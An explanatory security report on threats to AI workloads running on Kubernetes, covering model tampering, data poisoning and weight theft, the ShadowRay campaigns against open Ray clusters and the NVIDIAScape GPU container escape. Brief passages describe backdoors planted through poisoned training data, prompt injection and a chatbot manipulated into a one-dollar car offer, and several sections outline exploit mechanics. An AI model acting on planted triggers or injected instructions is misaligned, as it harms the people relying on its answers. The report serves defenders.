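# Threats to AI workloads on cloud native platforms: model tampering, data poisoning and intellectual property theft

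## How AI workloads run on Kubernetes, and what attackers want from them

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs on a group of machines. An operator specifies which programs to run and how many copies of each. Kubernetes then picks the machines, starts the programs and restarts any that fail. Each program runs in a container, which packages it with its dependencies. Containers on the same machine share its operating system kernel, which makes them lighter than virtual machines but less isolated from each other. Engineers call this kind of infrastructure "cloud native". The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the Linux Foundation, hosts Kubernetes and many of the tools around it.

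Companies first used Kubernetes for websites and business software. Many now use it for AI workloads, meaning jobs that prepare data for a model, train it, or serve its answers. *Kubernetes Established as the De Facto 'Operating System' for AI* (2026), CNCF's January announcement of its annual survey, reports that 66% of organizations that host generative AI models use Kubernetes for some or all of their inference (running a trained model to answer requests). That figure leaves out organizations that only buy access to other companies' models, and 44% of organizations do not yet run AI or machine-learning workloads on Kubernetes. In August, CNCF (2026) applied the same 66% to a wider group, organizations "using" generative AI workloads.

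Training a large model can cost millions of dollars, and the result is a file that someone can copy. The training data is often confidential, the machines are expensive, and the credentials that connect the system's components also give access to other systems. Specialists disagree about whether protecting these workloads requires new security methods or mainly careful use of existing ones.

### One model's path through a cluster

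Suppose an insurer uses several years of letters and case notes to adapt an open language model to answer its staff's questions about claims. The documents are kept in object storage, a cloud service that stores files in "buckets" and gives them to any program that presents a valid key. The bucket is usually outside the cluster, so anyone with the key can read or change its contents without going through Kubernetes.

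Inside the cluster, processing workers fetch the letters, remove duplicates, strip out names and cut the text into pieces for training. Each worker runs in a pod, which is one or more containers that run together. A node is a machine that runs pods, and a cluster is a set of nodes that operators manage as one.

To reach the bucket, a worker needs a service credential, which is a key or token that lets a program, rather than a person, use other systems. An operator can store a long-lived key as a Secret, an object that Kubernetes keeps and passes to the pod as a file or a setting. Or the pod can use its service account, which is its identity in the cluster, to get a temporary credential from the cloud provider. Temporary credentials are safer because a stolen one soon expires.

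The insurer's data team keeps its workers in a namespace, a named section of the cluster with its own pods, secrets and permissions. Other tenants (the customers or teams that share the cluster) have their own namespaces. Role-based access control (RBAC) controls who may do what in each namespace. A role lists kinds of object and the actions its holder may take on them. An August 2026 CNCF post on ungoverned AI tools gives the example of an automated agent whose only job is to restart a program, which requires permission to get, list and patch "deployments" in one namespace. An attacker who takes over an agent with that role cannot read secrets or reach into other namespaces, but could do both if the agent had the cluster-admin role, which permits every action across the cluster.

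A namespace separates names and permissions, but pods from different namespaces may still share a node and its kernel. They can also normally open connections to each other unless someone writes a network policy, which is a rule about which pods may connect to which.

Training comes next and needs graphics processors, or GPUs. The team submits a job, Kubernetes finds nodes with enough free GPUs and starts a pod on each, and the pods exchange intermediate results until the run ends. GPU nodes are expensive, so operators like to share them between tenants. *Cloud Native Security & AI*, a draft whitepaper from a CNCF working group, describes a risk of this sharing. Designers built GPUs mainly for speed, and GPUs separate one program's memory from another's less well than ordinary processors, which have had decades of work on that separation. The whitepaper's example is LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability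 that let one process recover data that another had left in a GPU's local memory.

Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights fills about 140 gigabytes. The training job also saves intermediate copies, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not waste the whole run. A late checkpoint may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished file, and it is often stored less securely.

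The finished file goes to a model registry, a catalogue that records each version and its origin. When the team deploys the model, Kubernetes accepts or rejects the workload before it runs, a step called admission control. A typical rule rejects any container image (the stored package from which a container starts) that lacks a valid cryptographic signature. The rule works on the pod's description, so it does not check weights that the container downloads after it starts. The team must arrange that check separately.

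The inference server downloads the weights, loads them into GPU memory and answers requests. Kubernetes keeps several copies of the server running behind one stable network address. The weights don't contain the insurer's current policy terms, so the application searches a database for passages close in meaning to the question and adds them to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Changing the documents in that database can alter the next answer without retraining the model.

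Staff send questions to the inference server through a gateway, which checks who they are, limits how many requests they can make and forwards the requests it allows. A network policy can make the gateway the only way in. Egress control limits what data may leave a system, where it may go and how fast. An inference server rarely needs to send 140 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address, and a good egress rule would block such a transfer.

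The gateway and the server both write logs. Because staff paste names and medical details into their questions, the logs become another store of confidential data. The CNCF working group says there seems to be no foolproof way to keep personal information out of the logs. If the insurer later trains a model on its logs, whatever users typed becomes training data.

### What there is to attack

An intruder in the insurer's system would find five kinds of asset.

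| Asset | Where it sits | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Object storage, registry, node disks, GPU memory | Copy the model, sell it, study it for weaknesses, or alter it |
| Training data | Object storage, disks of the processing workers, reused logs | Read confidential records or plant harmful examples |
| Data consulted while serving | Document stores and the retrieval database | Read it, or steer answers without touching the weights |
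| Credentials | Secrets, pod settings, gateway, sometimes logs | Enter other systems, or use paid models |
| Computing power | GPU nodes | Mine cryptocurrency or run other models |

Attackers want credentials and computing power in any cloud system. Credentials are useful mainly because they allow lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from the first system entered to others. AI has added a new use for them, LLMjacking, in which a thief runs AI models at the victim's expense. Three further threats target the weights and the two kinds of data, and they differ in the access an attacker needs.

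Model tampering is an unauthorised change to a model's weights, files or served answers. An attacker with write access to the storage bucket, the registry or a node's disk can alter the model after training. With control of the inference server or gateway, they can change its answers without altering the weights. They can also publish an altered model and wait for people to download it, which requires no access to the victim. Tampered weights can stay in use for a long time, since only 7% of organisations deploy models daily, according to CNCF's survey.

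Data poisoning means planting or altering data so that a model trained on it, or consulting it, misbehaves. One aim is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An attacker with write access to the bucket can poison the data, but such access often isn't necessary. If the pipeline collects public web pages or customers' emails, anyone who can publish a page or send an email can add poisoned data. CNCF's *AI Security Whitepaper Meeting Notes*, which record the preparation of the draft, trace poisoning to weak control over who can write training data, feedback through retrieval, and a lack of validation. Tighter permissions help restrict write access but do little about a harmful document that the pipeline collects in the normal way.

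Intellectual property theft is the unauthorised copying of weights, training data or other proprietary material. To steal a weights file, an attacker needs read access and a way to move a very large file out, so egress control matters more here than for tampering. Someone with an ordinary user account can also collect many of the model's answers and train an imitation on them, without access to the file. The working group's notes list consequences beyond the loss of the asset, including attacks on the applications that use the model.

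### What the CNCF draft adds to the ordinary threats

The task force writing *Cloud Native Security & AI* was meeting by October 2024 and had a complete draft ready for wider review by November 2025. CNCF does not appear to have issued a final version since. Two of its web pages from 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Technical Community Group* and *TAG Security and Compliance*, do not mention one, but neither is a full list of publications, so a final version may exist.

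The draft begins with threats that apply to any program on Kubernetes. Intruders forge identities or exploit accounts with excessive permissions. They read unencrypted databases, break out of badly configured containers to the host machine, and insert malicious code into third-party software or into the automated pipelines that build and release programs. For protection against these threats, the working group relies on the foundation's general guidance, the *Cloud Native Security Whitepaper*, which Krieger, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) had revised three years earlier.

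The group also lists threats involving data. Attackers can poison a dataset by mixing, inserting or deleting records. Wrong labels can mislead training, data sources may be malicious or raise questions of ownership, and a model's answers may reveal confidential material. The list also includes data volume, because more storage and more transfers create more places to attack.

The list about models covers theft, third-party models of uncertain origin, and weaknesses in the tools used to move a model from training to production. It also includes inputs crafted to make a model produce errors, manipulation through prompts, and harmful or misleading output.

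Many of these entries are familiar security failures with a new target. Stealing a model through unauthorised access, for example, is a failure of access control. Tampering may be harder to detect, because a person who looks only at a model's results may not notice it. An engineer can compare two versions of an ordinary program's source code and read what changed, but comparing two weights files shows only which numbers differ, not what the change does.

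Most of the remedies in the draft are established. The group recommends RBAC, namespaces, network policies, encrypted connections between services, and software that watches running containers for suspicious behaviour. It also proposes that teams sign models with the tools that already sign container images. The group acknowledges that existing tools often don't cover GPU workloads, that rules for protecting a model's integrity during release are largely absent, and that poisoned datasets remain hard to detect.

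The draft gives little real-world evidence to support its lists. Of its four examples of AI security incidents, only one concerns serving infrastructure. It is a chain of flaws in TorchServe, a program for serving models, listed as CVE-2023-43654 in the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities. The draft explains what attackers could do with those flaws but doesn't describe an actual attack. The other three examples didn't involve a break-in to a cluster: researchers found child sexual abuse material in a public image dataset, Samsung engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT, and a user talked a car dealer's chatbot into offering a car for one dollar.

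### Two views of how new the risk is

At a November 2024 meeting, the task force asked whether AI systems could reuse existing security practices, and what was new. Practitioners have since given two answers.

CNCF's *LLMs on Kubernetes Part 1* (2026), a March post on the foundation's blog, argues that large language models (LLMs), which take in and produce text, present a different threat model (an account of who might attack what, and how) and need controls that Kubernetes does not provide. In its example, a model server runs in one pod and users reach it through a chat page. The pods are healthy and the logs are clean, but Kubernetes cannot tell whether a prompt should go through, whether an answer contains a password, or whether the model should have access to a particular tool. Kubernetes can isolate the pod, but the system inside still takes text from strangers and decides what to do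 with it, perhaps with access to internal services and credentials.

The post covers four risks from a list by OWASP, which publishes security guidance: prompt injection, in which a user's text overrides the model's instructions; disclosure of sensitive information; untrustworthy third-party models; and models with too much power to act. For most of these, it recommends a policy layer in front of the model that inspects prompts, answers and tool use. For third-party models, it recommends checking origin and integrity at deployment, because the policy layer cannot do this.

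The post explains each risk by a parallel that Kubernetes operators already know, which weakens the claim of a difference in kind. A model that reveals a key resembles a program that writes one to its logs, and a model with too many tools resembles a program with cluster-admin. Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. This last parallel is limited, because a programmer can keep commands and data apart in a database query, while a language model receives both as text and responds probabilistically. A filter in front of the model can therefore lower the risk but not remove it.

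CNCF published the post in collaboration with two companies, Cloudsmith and MetalBear, and it is also not an official position of the foundation. Page (2026) had already used the same opening in *LLMs on Kubernetes*, published on MetalBear's blog in February. InfoQ's *CNCF Warns Kubernetes Alone Is Not Enough to Secure LLM Workloads* nevertheless attributed the argument to CNCF itself.

Sysdig, which sells security monitoring for containers, takes the opposite view. In its November 2025 paper *AIBOM*, Morin calls AI security regular security "with a twist" and a model just software on specialised hardware. The title stands for "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the model, its data and the software around it. Morin goes through the system layer by layer and finds that most of the risks, and their remedies, are already familiar to security teams. These risks include accounts with excessive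 permissions, exposed interfaces, unpatched libraries and keys left in container images.

Morin does allow for "a handful of entirely new risks", but is not quite consistent about which they are. Morin first describes prompt injection and data poisoning as known patterns from older machine-learning research, then lists them among the things that are different. Both descriptions can be true, because a threat long known to machine-learning researchers may be new to the people who run clusters, who have no established control for it. Among Sysdig's other publications, *What's Old Is New Again* maintains that AI brings familiar challenges back in new places, while *Securing AI* stresses the "unique risks" of highly interconnected systems that hold large amounts of sensitive data.

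Google's guidance for its Kubernetes service is compatible with both views. According to InfoQ's *GKE Security Blueprint Joins Growing List of Cloud AI Frameworks* (2026), Google treats infrastructure, model integrity and application security as three layers, and argues that the move from prototype to production has outpaced traditional security models. Some of that lag is neglect. CNCF's *A Blueprint for Zero Trust AI on Kubernetes* (2025) reports that developers share most open-source AI projects as they are and leave the hardening to whoever deploys them, which fits Sysdig's diagnosis better than a theory of new threats. The August 2026 CNCF post, which covers AI tools in software delivery rather than model serving, also finds that mature cloud native projects meet most of the need. The gaps it identifies are in inspecting prompts, discovering AI agents and setting rules for their use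 of tools.

Both sides of this argument accept that access control is necessary, and neither claims that it can check what a prompt says. They disagree about which failures do the damage, and incidents can help settle that. If a thief finds a key in an exposed settings file and downloads the insurer's weights, Sysdig's view fits, because a narrower permission or an egress rule would have stopped the theft. But if a claimant sends in a letter written to mislead the model, and an authorised worker adds it to the training data as intended, the model misbehaves even though every permission is correct and every pod is healthy.

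## ShadowRay: attacks on Ray clusters left open to the internet

Ray is open-source software that spreads Python programs over many machines. A developer marks the parts of a program that can run separately. Ray sends each part to a machine with room for it, collects the results and reruns the parts that fail. AI teams use it to prepare training data, train models and serve them. Anyscale, which maintains Ray and sells a hosted version, names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users.

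A Ray cluster has one head node, which coordinates the work, and any number of worker nodes. On Kubernetes, an add-on called KubeRay creates each Ray node as a pod. The head node runs a web dashboard for monitoring the cluster, alongside a job interface that accepts programs over the network. To remove duplicate letters from its training data, the insurer's data team would send a script to the job interface, and Ray would run it across the workers.

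### Why the job interface gives full control

Until November 2025, Ray's job interface could not check who had sent a program. Ray's developers warn on its *Security* page that anyone who can reach the interface can run any code on the cluster.

Such code has the same permissions as Ray's own workers. It can read their files, as well as their environment variables, which often include service credentials. Ray does not isolate jobs from each other, so the code may also access other teams' work on the same Ray cluster. Admission control does not block it, because Ray jobs run inside pods that Kubernetes has already accepted.

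The security firm Bishop Fox reported the missing authentication to Anyscale on 28 August 2023. It became public that November as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. It was one of five Ray flaws that several researchers had found. Anyscale fixed the other four but disputed this one.

### The first campaign, September 2023 to March 2024

In March 2024 Oligo Security, which sells software for monitoring running applications, reported that attackers had been breaking into Ray clusters for about seven months. The oldest trace, from 5 September 2023, was a reverse shell, a connection that a compromised machine opens to the attacker's server and that lets the attacker send it commands. Bishop Fox had privately reported the flaw only eight days earlier, and it did not become public for another two months, so the attackers had probably found the open interface themselves.

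To find victims, the attackers sent Ray servers a small job that looked up a domain name belonging to a free security-testing service. The service notified the attackers of each lookup, which revealed the server's address and showed that it would run their jobs.

Most of the clusters Oligo identified already had cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells on them. One of the attackers' mining accounts ranked 148th of 3,216 in its pool, a group of miners who share their earnings. Oligo also saw in the job history on Ray's dashboard that the attackers had copied files of password hashes, the scrambled form in which a system stores passwords. The victims included medical companies, video analytics firms and universities.

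Oligo also found credentials on the compromised machines. The table lists what a thief could have done with them. For most of the credentials, Oligo did not show that anyone had used them this way.

| Found on compromised machines | What it would have allowed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI tokens | Spending the company's credit |
| Tokens for Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models | Opening private repositories and replacing the company's models |
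| Stripe tokens | Taking money from payment accounts |
| Slack tokens | Reading and sending the company's messages |
| Database passwords | Copying production databases, and in some cases altering or encrypting them |
| SSH private keys | Logging in to other machines built from the same template |
| Administrator access to Kubernetes | Reading secrets and taking over other workloads in the cluster |

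The last row matters most for a shared cluster. On at least one victim's system, the KubeRay add-on ran with administrator permissions, so an intruder who got in through Ray could have reached tenants who had never used Ray.

Oligo counted hundreds of compromised clusters and estimated that the machines involved might be worth almost a billion dollars. That figure is the value of the hardware attackers may have been able to use, not what victims lost or attackers earned. Mining brings in far less than the machines cost.

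MITRE's *ShadowRay* entry, part of a widely used catalogue of attacks, repeats the researchers' claim that this was the first known exploitation of AI workloads through a flaw in AI infrastructure. It gives March 2024 as the end of the campaign, but that is just the month in which Oligo published its findings.

### ShadowRay 2.0

On 18 November 2025, Oligo's Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported a second campaign in *ShadowRay 2.0*. They attribute it to new attackers, who used the name IronErn440 and may have been active since September 2024.

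The attackers used the same lookup trick to find servers, but now ran some of the searches from compromised clusters. Each cluster sent test jobs to other Ray dashboards, so the campaign could spread like a worm. The dashboard displays error messages from failed jobs, so the attackers could see why a program had failed and send a corrected one. Leftover comments in their code suggest that a language model wrote parts of it.

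The attackers used Ray's scheduler to reach the rest of a cluster. Ray normally chooses the machine for each task, but a program can also specify a node, such as one that holds the data it needs. The attackers' program got a list of all working nodes from Ray and sent each one a task that downloaded and ran the malware. This lateral movement required no stolen password or second vulnerability. Because Ray distributes ordinary jobs in the same way, the intrusion is hard to spot in the traffic between nodes. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand nodes and would cost over $3 million a year to rent at standard prices.

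The attackers installed cryptocurrency miners on these nodes. One of their programs checked how many processors the cluster had and took only 60% of them, which made the theft harder to notice. They also named the miners after ordinary system processes. On some machines the miner filled almost 24 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle. Several criminal groups competed for the same machines and often shut down each other's miners and the owner's jobs. The attackers also used some clusters to flood other servers with connections.

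Every 15 minutes the compromised machines fetched new instructions from a project on GitLab. GitLab removed the project on 5 November after Oligo reported it, and within days the attackers moved to GitHub. When GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account in under two hours. An egress rule that let the Ray pods contact only the addresses they needed would probably have stopped more of this activity than the takedowns did.

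Lumelsky and Elbaz also report that the attackers stole credentials that gave full control of a MySQL database behind a production application. On many machines, the attackers could also reach cloud keys, security tokens and the owners' model files. From one server they could open a shared disk with 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets, which the researchers describe as several years of the company's work.

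### How many Ray servers are exposed

Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 230,000, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The figure comes from Shodan, a search engine that contacts internet addresses and records their responses, so it counts addresses that responded like a Ray dashboard.

The researchers say that only a portion of the servers counted were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised, and that some were honeypots, decoys that record what attackers do. They don't give the size of either group. The total is therefore not a count of victims, or even of servers that would run a stranger's job. When Anyscale released a tool in 2024 for checking one's own cluster, it noted that an open port does not show that Ray is the program behind it, or that the program accepts requests without authentication.

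The count can also be lower than the number of machines, because a single dashboard may control a thousand nodes. It leaves out clusters that an attacker can reach only from inside a company's network.

The growth is even harder to interpret. A caption in the same article calls it a tenfold increase to more than 200,000, which implies about 20,000 servers earlier rather than a few thousand. Publicity about the first campaign may also have led more people to set up decoys. The number of reachable dashboards probably did rise a lot, since Ray became more popular, but it is unclear from the figures how much of the rise was in real, unprotected clusters.

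### Whether anyone altered a model

An intruder with this access could tamper with a model, because code running on a training node can usually read and write the same storage as the training job. The intruder could change the data, replace a checkpoint or edit the finished weights. Oligo Security warned in 2024 that attackers could infect models during training. It also watched a compromised cluster answer a user's query in real time, and noted that an intruder could have changed the answer.

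Oligo's researchers observed cryptocurrency mining, stolen password hashes and database credentials, and the use of victims' machines to attack others. Neither of Oligo's reports documents an altered or stolen model. Lumelsky and Elbaz write only that attackers "could steal" the weights they found.

This absence of evidence does not rule out tampering. Much of what Oligo knows comes from the job history, which records programs submitted to Ray but not commands typed into a reverse shell. In the second campaign, one such shell stayed open for 22 hours. To rule out tampering, a victim would need a trusted record of the weights from before the intrusion, which may not exist for a model still in training.

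Still, the attackers' behaviour suggests little interest in the models. They looked for machines with powerful GPUs, and groups competing for computing power often shut down the owner's jobs to get more of it. Mining cryptocurrency pays immediately and works the same way on every victim, whereas to profit from an altered model, an attacker would have to learn what it was for and who relied on it.

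### The argument over insecure defaults

Anyscale does not accept that CVE-2023-48022 is a vulnerability. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (November 2023) argues that Ray is meant to run code sent from elsewhere. A vulnerability normally gives someone a power they should not have, but Ray's design already allows anyone who can reach the dashboard to run code. On this view, they gain nothing new, and the operator has to protect the cluster from outside by keeping untrusted machines from reaching it.

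Anyscale also said it had not added authentication because it feared users would rely too much on a login and neglect to secure the surrounding network. But it conceded that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer of security.

Oligo replied that many ready-made templates for running Ray in the cloud set the dashboard to accept connections on all of a machine's network addresses, and that Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged the same setting. The setting has a practical purpose, since other pods cannot reach a program that listens only on its own pod's internal address. It does not by itself expose the dashboard to the internet, but once it is in place, a single mistake in a firewall or load balancer is enough to do so. Industry experts Oligo consulted did not know the job interface existed.

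A "disputed" label means that the CVE programme has not decided who is right, and many scanning tools skip entries that carry it. In March 2024 Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities (OSV) did not list the flaw at all. The database now has an entry, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), which still carried the label in August 2026. A security team that relied on its scanner could have run an open Ray cluster for years without a warning.

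Anyscale is right that Ray worked as documented, and the documentation was clear. But people who copy a deployment template have not always read the security page, and two campaigns found many clusters left open to the internet against its advice. A safer default would have protected those operators whether or not the behavior counts as a vulnerability, which is partly a matter of definition.

### Attackers inside the trusted network

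Anyscale's position also depends on the network being trustworthy once outsiders are shut out. Two developments in 2026 bear on that.

SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* describes a worm that the security company's researchers found on 28 April 2026. The worm steals credentials and spreads through exposed Ray, Docker, Kubernetes, Redis and MongoDB servers, and through flaws in web applications. It starts by deleting the tools of another criminal group, TeamPCP. SentinelLABS suspects that a former member of TeamPCP is behind the worm but has no evidence.

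The PCPJack worm attacks Ray through the job interface, as the ShadowRay campaigns did. It submits a job that collects credentials and installs the worm. It targets Ray servers on the internet and on the internal networks of machines it has already infected. A Ray cluster shielded from the internet by a firewall is therefore still at risk if, for example, a neighbouring web server has an unpatched flaw. On Kubernetes, the worm looks for the service account token in the pod it has entered and uses it to read secrets elsewhere in the cluster.

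Unlike the ShadowRay attackers, PCPJack's operator installed no miners. SentinelLABS expects the operator to make money from fraud, spam, extortion or selling stolen access. A second set of tools on the same server also gathered OpenAI and Anthropic keys, which are useful for LLMjacking. The worm's code shows how it attacks Ray, but not how many clusters it has infected.

The other development is an attack on developers' own computers. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains for Anyscale how a web page could send jobs to a copy of Ray running on a visitor's laptop. Ray blocked requests labelled as coming from a browser, but a page's script could change that label in Firefox and Safari. A second trick made the browser treat the attacker's site and the local Ray server as the same site. The developer only had to visit the page or be shown a malicious advertisement.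 Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw in November 2025. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it.

In both cases the request comes from a machine inside the boundary. Saglam acknowledges that every host inside the boundary is in effect authorised to submit work, and recommends that operators use authentication as well as isolation.

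### Authentication in later releases

Ray 2.52.0 also introduced token authentication, which requires every machine and user to present a shared secret. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced it three days after Oligo's second report. The feature was off until an operator enabled it. The announcement wrongly calls it "opt-out", but Saglam's post of August 2026 calls it opt-in.

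The dispute then resumed over the new feature. On 26 November 2025, the security company VulnCheck issued a separate CVE because authentication was off by default, and rated it 9.3 out of 10. According to *CVE-2025-34351* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, VulnCheck withdrew it six days later. The CVE programme, which had not taken a side before, sided with Anyscale this time. Its dispute process found no valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model, and found that the new CVE overlapped with CVE-2023-48022.

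Anyscale has since been turning authentication on by default in stages. Ray 2.59, released on 2 October 2026, does so for clusters that a program starts on its own machine. A developer who starts a head node by hand gets authentication only if a token already exists, and otherwise sees a warning. According to its documentation, Ray 2.61 extends the default to all clusters, including those that span many machines. But in late November the newest version on PyPI, the site from which most Python users install software, was still 2.60.1. The kind of clusters that both ShadowRay campaigns attacked could therefore still start without authentication unless someone had set it up.

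Older versions will also remain in use. Eight releases from 2.53 to 2.58 made up more than half of Ray downloads over a recent quarter, according to pepy.tech's *ray* page. All eight include tokens but leave them off by default. Some of these downloads come from automated builds, so they are only a rough guide to what companies run.

Some platforms add their own protections to Ray clusters. Red Hat does this by default in OpenShift AI 3.0, its Kubernetes-based product for AI work.

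Requiring a token would have stopped strangers from submitting jobs in both campaigns. It offers less protection against an intruder who has already taken over a machine that holds a copy of the token. Everyone on a Ray cluster shares the same token, it never expires, and it crosses the network in readable form unless the operator adds encryption.

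## NVIDIAScape: escaping from a GPU container to the host machine

A container can normally use only its own files and processes, so it cannot reach the GPU of the machine it runs on (the host) until more privileged software attaches the GPU to it. On machines with NVIDIA hardware, that software is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. In a Kubernetes cluster, NVIDIA's GPU Operator installs the toolkit on the GPU nodes.

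In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed NVIDIAScape, a flaw in the toolkit that let a specially built container image take control of the host. The ShadowRay attackers had to find a job interface left open to a network, but an attacker using NVIDIAScape only needs to run an image on a GPU node, which many AI cloud providers let any paying customer do.

### How a container gets a GPU

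When Kubernetes starts a pod, a program called a container runtime creates each container. It sets up the container's separate view of files and processes, applies security restrictions and then starts the program inside.

The toolkit adds a step to this sequence by registering a hook, a helper program that the runtime calls at a set point during start-up. The hook finds the GPU's device files and driver libraries on the host and mounts them, so that they appear in the container's file system. The runtime then finishes its work and starts the container's program.

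The helper runs on the host with root privileges, which give it unlimited control of the machine, because a container is not allowed to attach devices to itself. It also handles files chosen by the image's author. As Wiz explains in its analysis of an earlier flaw, some of the container's restrictions are not yet in force when the helper runs. A mistake in the helper can therefore give the image's author direct control of the host.

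### How an image could take over the helper

Linux programs receive named settings, called environment variables, when they start. An image can define these variables for the program inside the container. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that one of the toolkit's hooks also received them, because hooks of that type inherit the image's variables unless a developer prevents it.

Some of these settings determine what additional code a program loads. An attacker could put a code file in the image and a setting that pointed to it, and the helper would then load the file and run it as root on the host. The Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) also attributes the flaw to a failure to restrict these settings before the hook starts.

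The attack didn't require memory corruption or guesswork. The image definition was three lines long, excluding the attacker's code. Wiz's researchers demonstrated it in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking competition, and won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek. NVIDIA released a fix on 15 July, and Wiz published its account two days later.

NVIDIA rated the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, at 9.0 out of 10. Its bulletin, which CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces, lists toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and GPU Operator versions up to 25.3.0 as affected. Toolkit 1.17.8 and GPU Operator 25.3.1 fix the flaw. Users who could not update at once could disable the faulty hook.

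Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments, The Hacker News reported. This figure measures how common the vulnerable software was. A stranger could not necessarily have broken into all of those environments, because many companies run only images they have built or checked themselves. For the same reason, Wiz advised operators to start by patching machines that run images from untrusted or public sources, whether or not those machines are reachable from the internet.

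### Four flaws in under two years

NVIDIAScape was the third serious escape flaw in the toolkit in ten months, and a fourth followed in 2026.

| Flaw | Made public | Severity | Toolkit versions affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2, but incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | 8.3 | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | July 2025 | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
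| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 8.5 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

Wiz also found the first of these vulnerabilities, a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The toolkit checked that the libraries it was about to mount were inside the container, then mounted them one after another. The first mount could rearrange the files, so a path that had passed the check could lead somewhere else by the time the toolkit used it. Wiz used this flaw to make the host's whole file system appear inside a container.

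The container could only read those files, but they included the Unix socket through which the host's container runtime receives commands. Linux lets a program send messages through a socket even when the filesystem containing it is read-only. Wiz used the socket to start a second container with full privileges, which gave it complete control of the host.

Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* describes how, even after NVIDIA's first patch, a specially built container could bypass the check and reach the host's files in a default installation. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359*, the second fix stops the toolkit from mounting a container's own copies of certain compatibility libraries into the default library path. Operators who turn that feature back on in version 1.17.4 reintroduce the flaw.

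The hook behind NVIDIAScape handles the same compatibility libraries. Much of the trouble therefore comes from one feature, which helps containers and host drivers of different versions work together. Some operators had avoided the two earlier flaws by using the Container Device Interface, a newer standard for attaching hardware to containers, but this did not protect them from NVIDIAScape if they ran a toolkit older than 1.17.5.

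In the 2026 flaw, the toolkit again acts on a check that no longer holds. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* rates an attack as difficult but requiring few privileges, and offers no practical workaround other than updating. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1 as affected.

Similar flaws exist outside GPU software. Velasco's *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* describes three in runC, the program that creates containers on most systems, with or without a GPU. In two of them, an attacker swaps a file for a link while runC is mounting it, much as in CVE-2024-0132. Any privileged program that prepares a container from untrusted files faces this problem, and a GPU node runs one more such program than an ordinary node does. Attackers can also exploit the GPU hardware itself. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats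 ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that researchers gained root on a host by flipping bits in the memory of a workstation GPU.

### What root on a shared node exposes

Suppose the insurer rents space on a provider's cluster, and its inference server shares a node with another customer's pod. Separate namespaces, RBAC and a network policy keep the two customers apart. The other customer then runs an image that exploits NVIDIAScape and gains root access to the node.

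RBAC governs requests to Kubernetes, so it doesn't stop an attacker with root on the node from reading the node's disks and memory directly. Network policies usually take effect on the node itself, so the attacker can remove them. The attacker can now access three kinds of the insurer's assets.

The inference server has probably saved the model's weights to a file on the node's disk before loading them into the GPU. The intruder can copy that file, or change it and wait for the server to restart. To get 140 gigabytes out unnoticed, the intruder still has to pass any firewall beyond the node, which is a reason to enforce egress control there as well.

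**Prompts and answers.** Staff connect to the server over an encrypted link, but the server has to decrypt each question before the model can process it. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that prompts, answers and weights are all unencrypted in the host's memory during inference. The intruder can read the medical details in the questions and change the answers.

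An attacker with root on the node can read any Secret that Kubernetes has given the insurer's pod. If one of them is a long-lived key to the insurer's storage bucket, the attacker could access the training data from anywhere, even after the provider had repaired the node. The node also holds its own credentials for communicating with the rest of the cluster.

Wiz used CVE-2024-0132 to test how far an intruder could get at real providers that had not yet fixed it. Its researchers rented ordinary customer accounts and ran an image containing the exploit. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes two of the results.

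At Replicate, a company that runs models for its customers, researchers escaped to the node and found the password to a central database, which held the queue of work for all customers' public and private models. With that password, an attacker could have read and interfered with other people's prompts and the models' outputs.

At Paperspace, a GPU service owned by DigitalOcean, the node held Kubernetes credentials that gave access to a cluster of 727 nodes, including customers' models, source code and secrets. A container escape alone gives control of one machine, but the credentials on it extended that control to hundreds. The intruder in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 went further, moving from one pod into several clusters.

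The same exploit achieved much less at Microsoft's Azure. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) say in the abstract of their talk, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, that the outcomes at the three providers ranged from minor impact to complete takeover. According to a third party's summary of the talk, they reached no other customer's data at Azure, were detected by Replicate's defenders, and compromised more than ten providers. The flaw was identical everywhere, so the differences came from what each provider had placed around the container and left on the node.

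### No known attacks outside research

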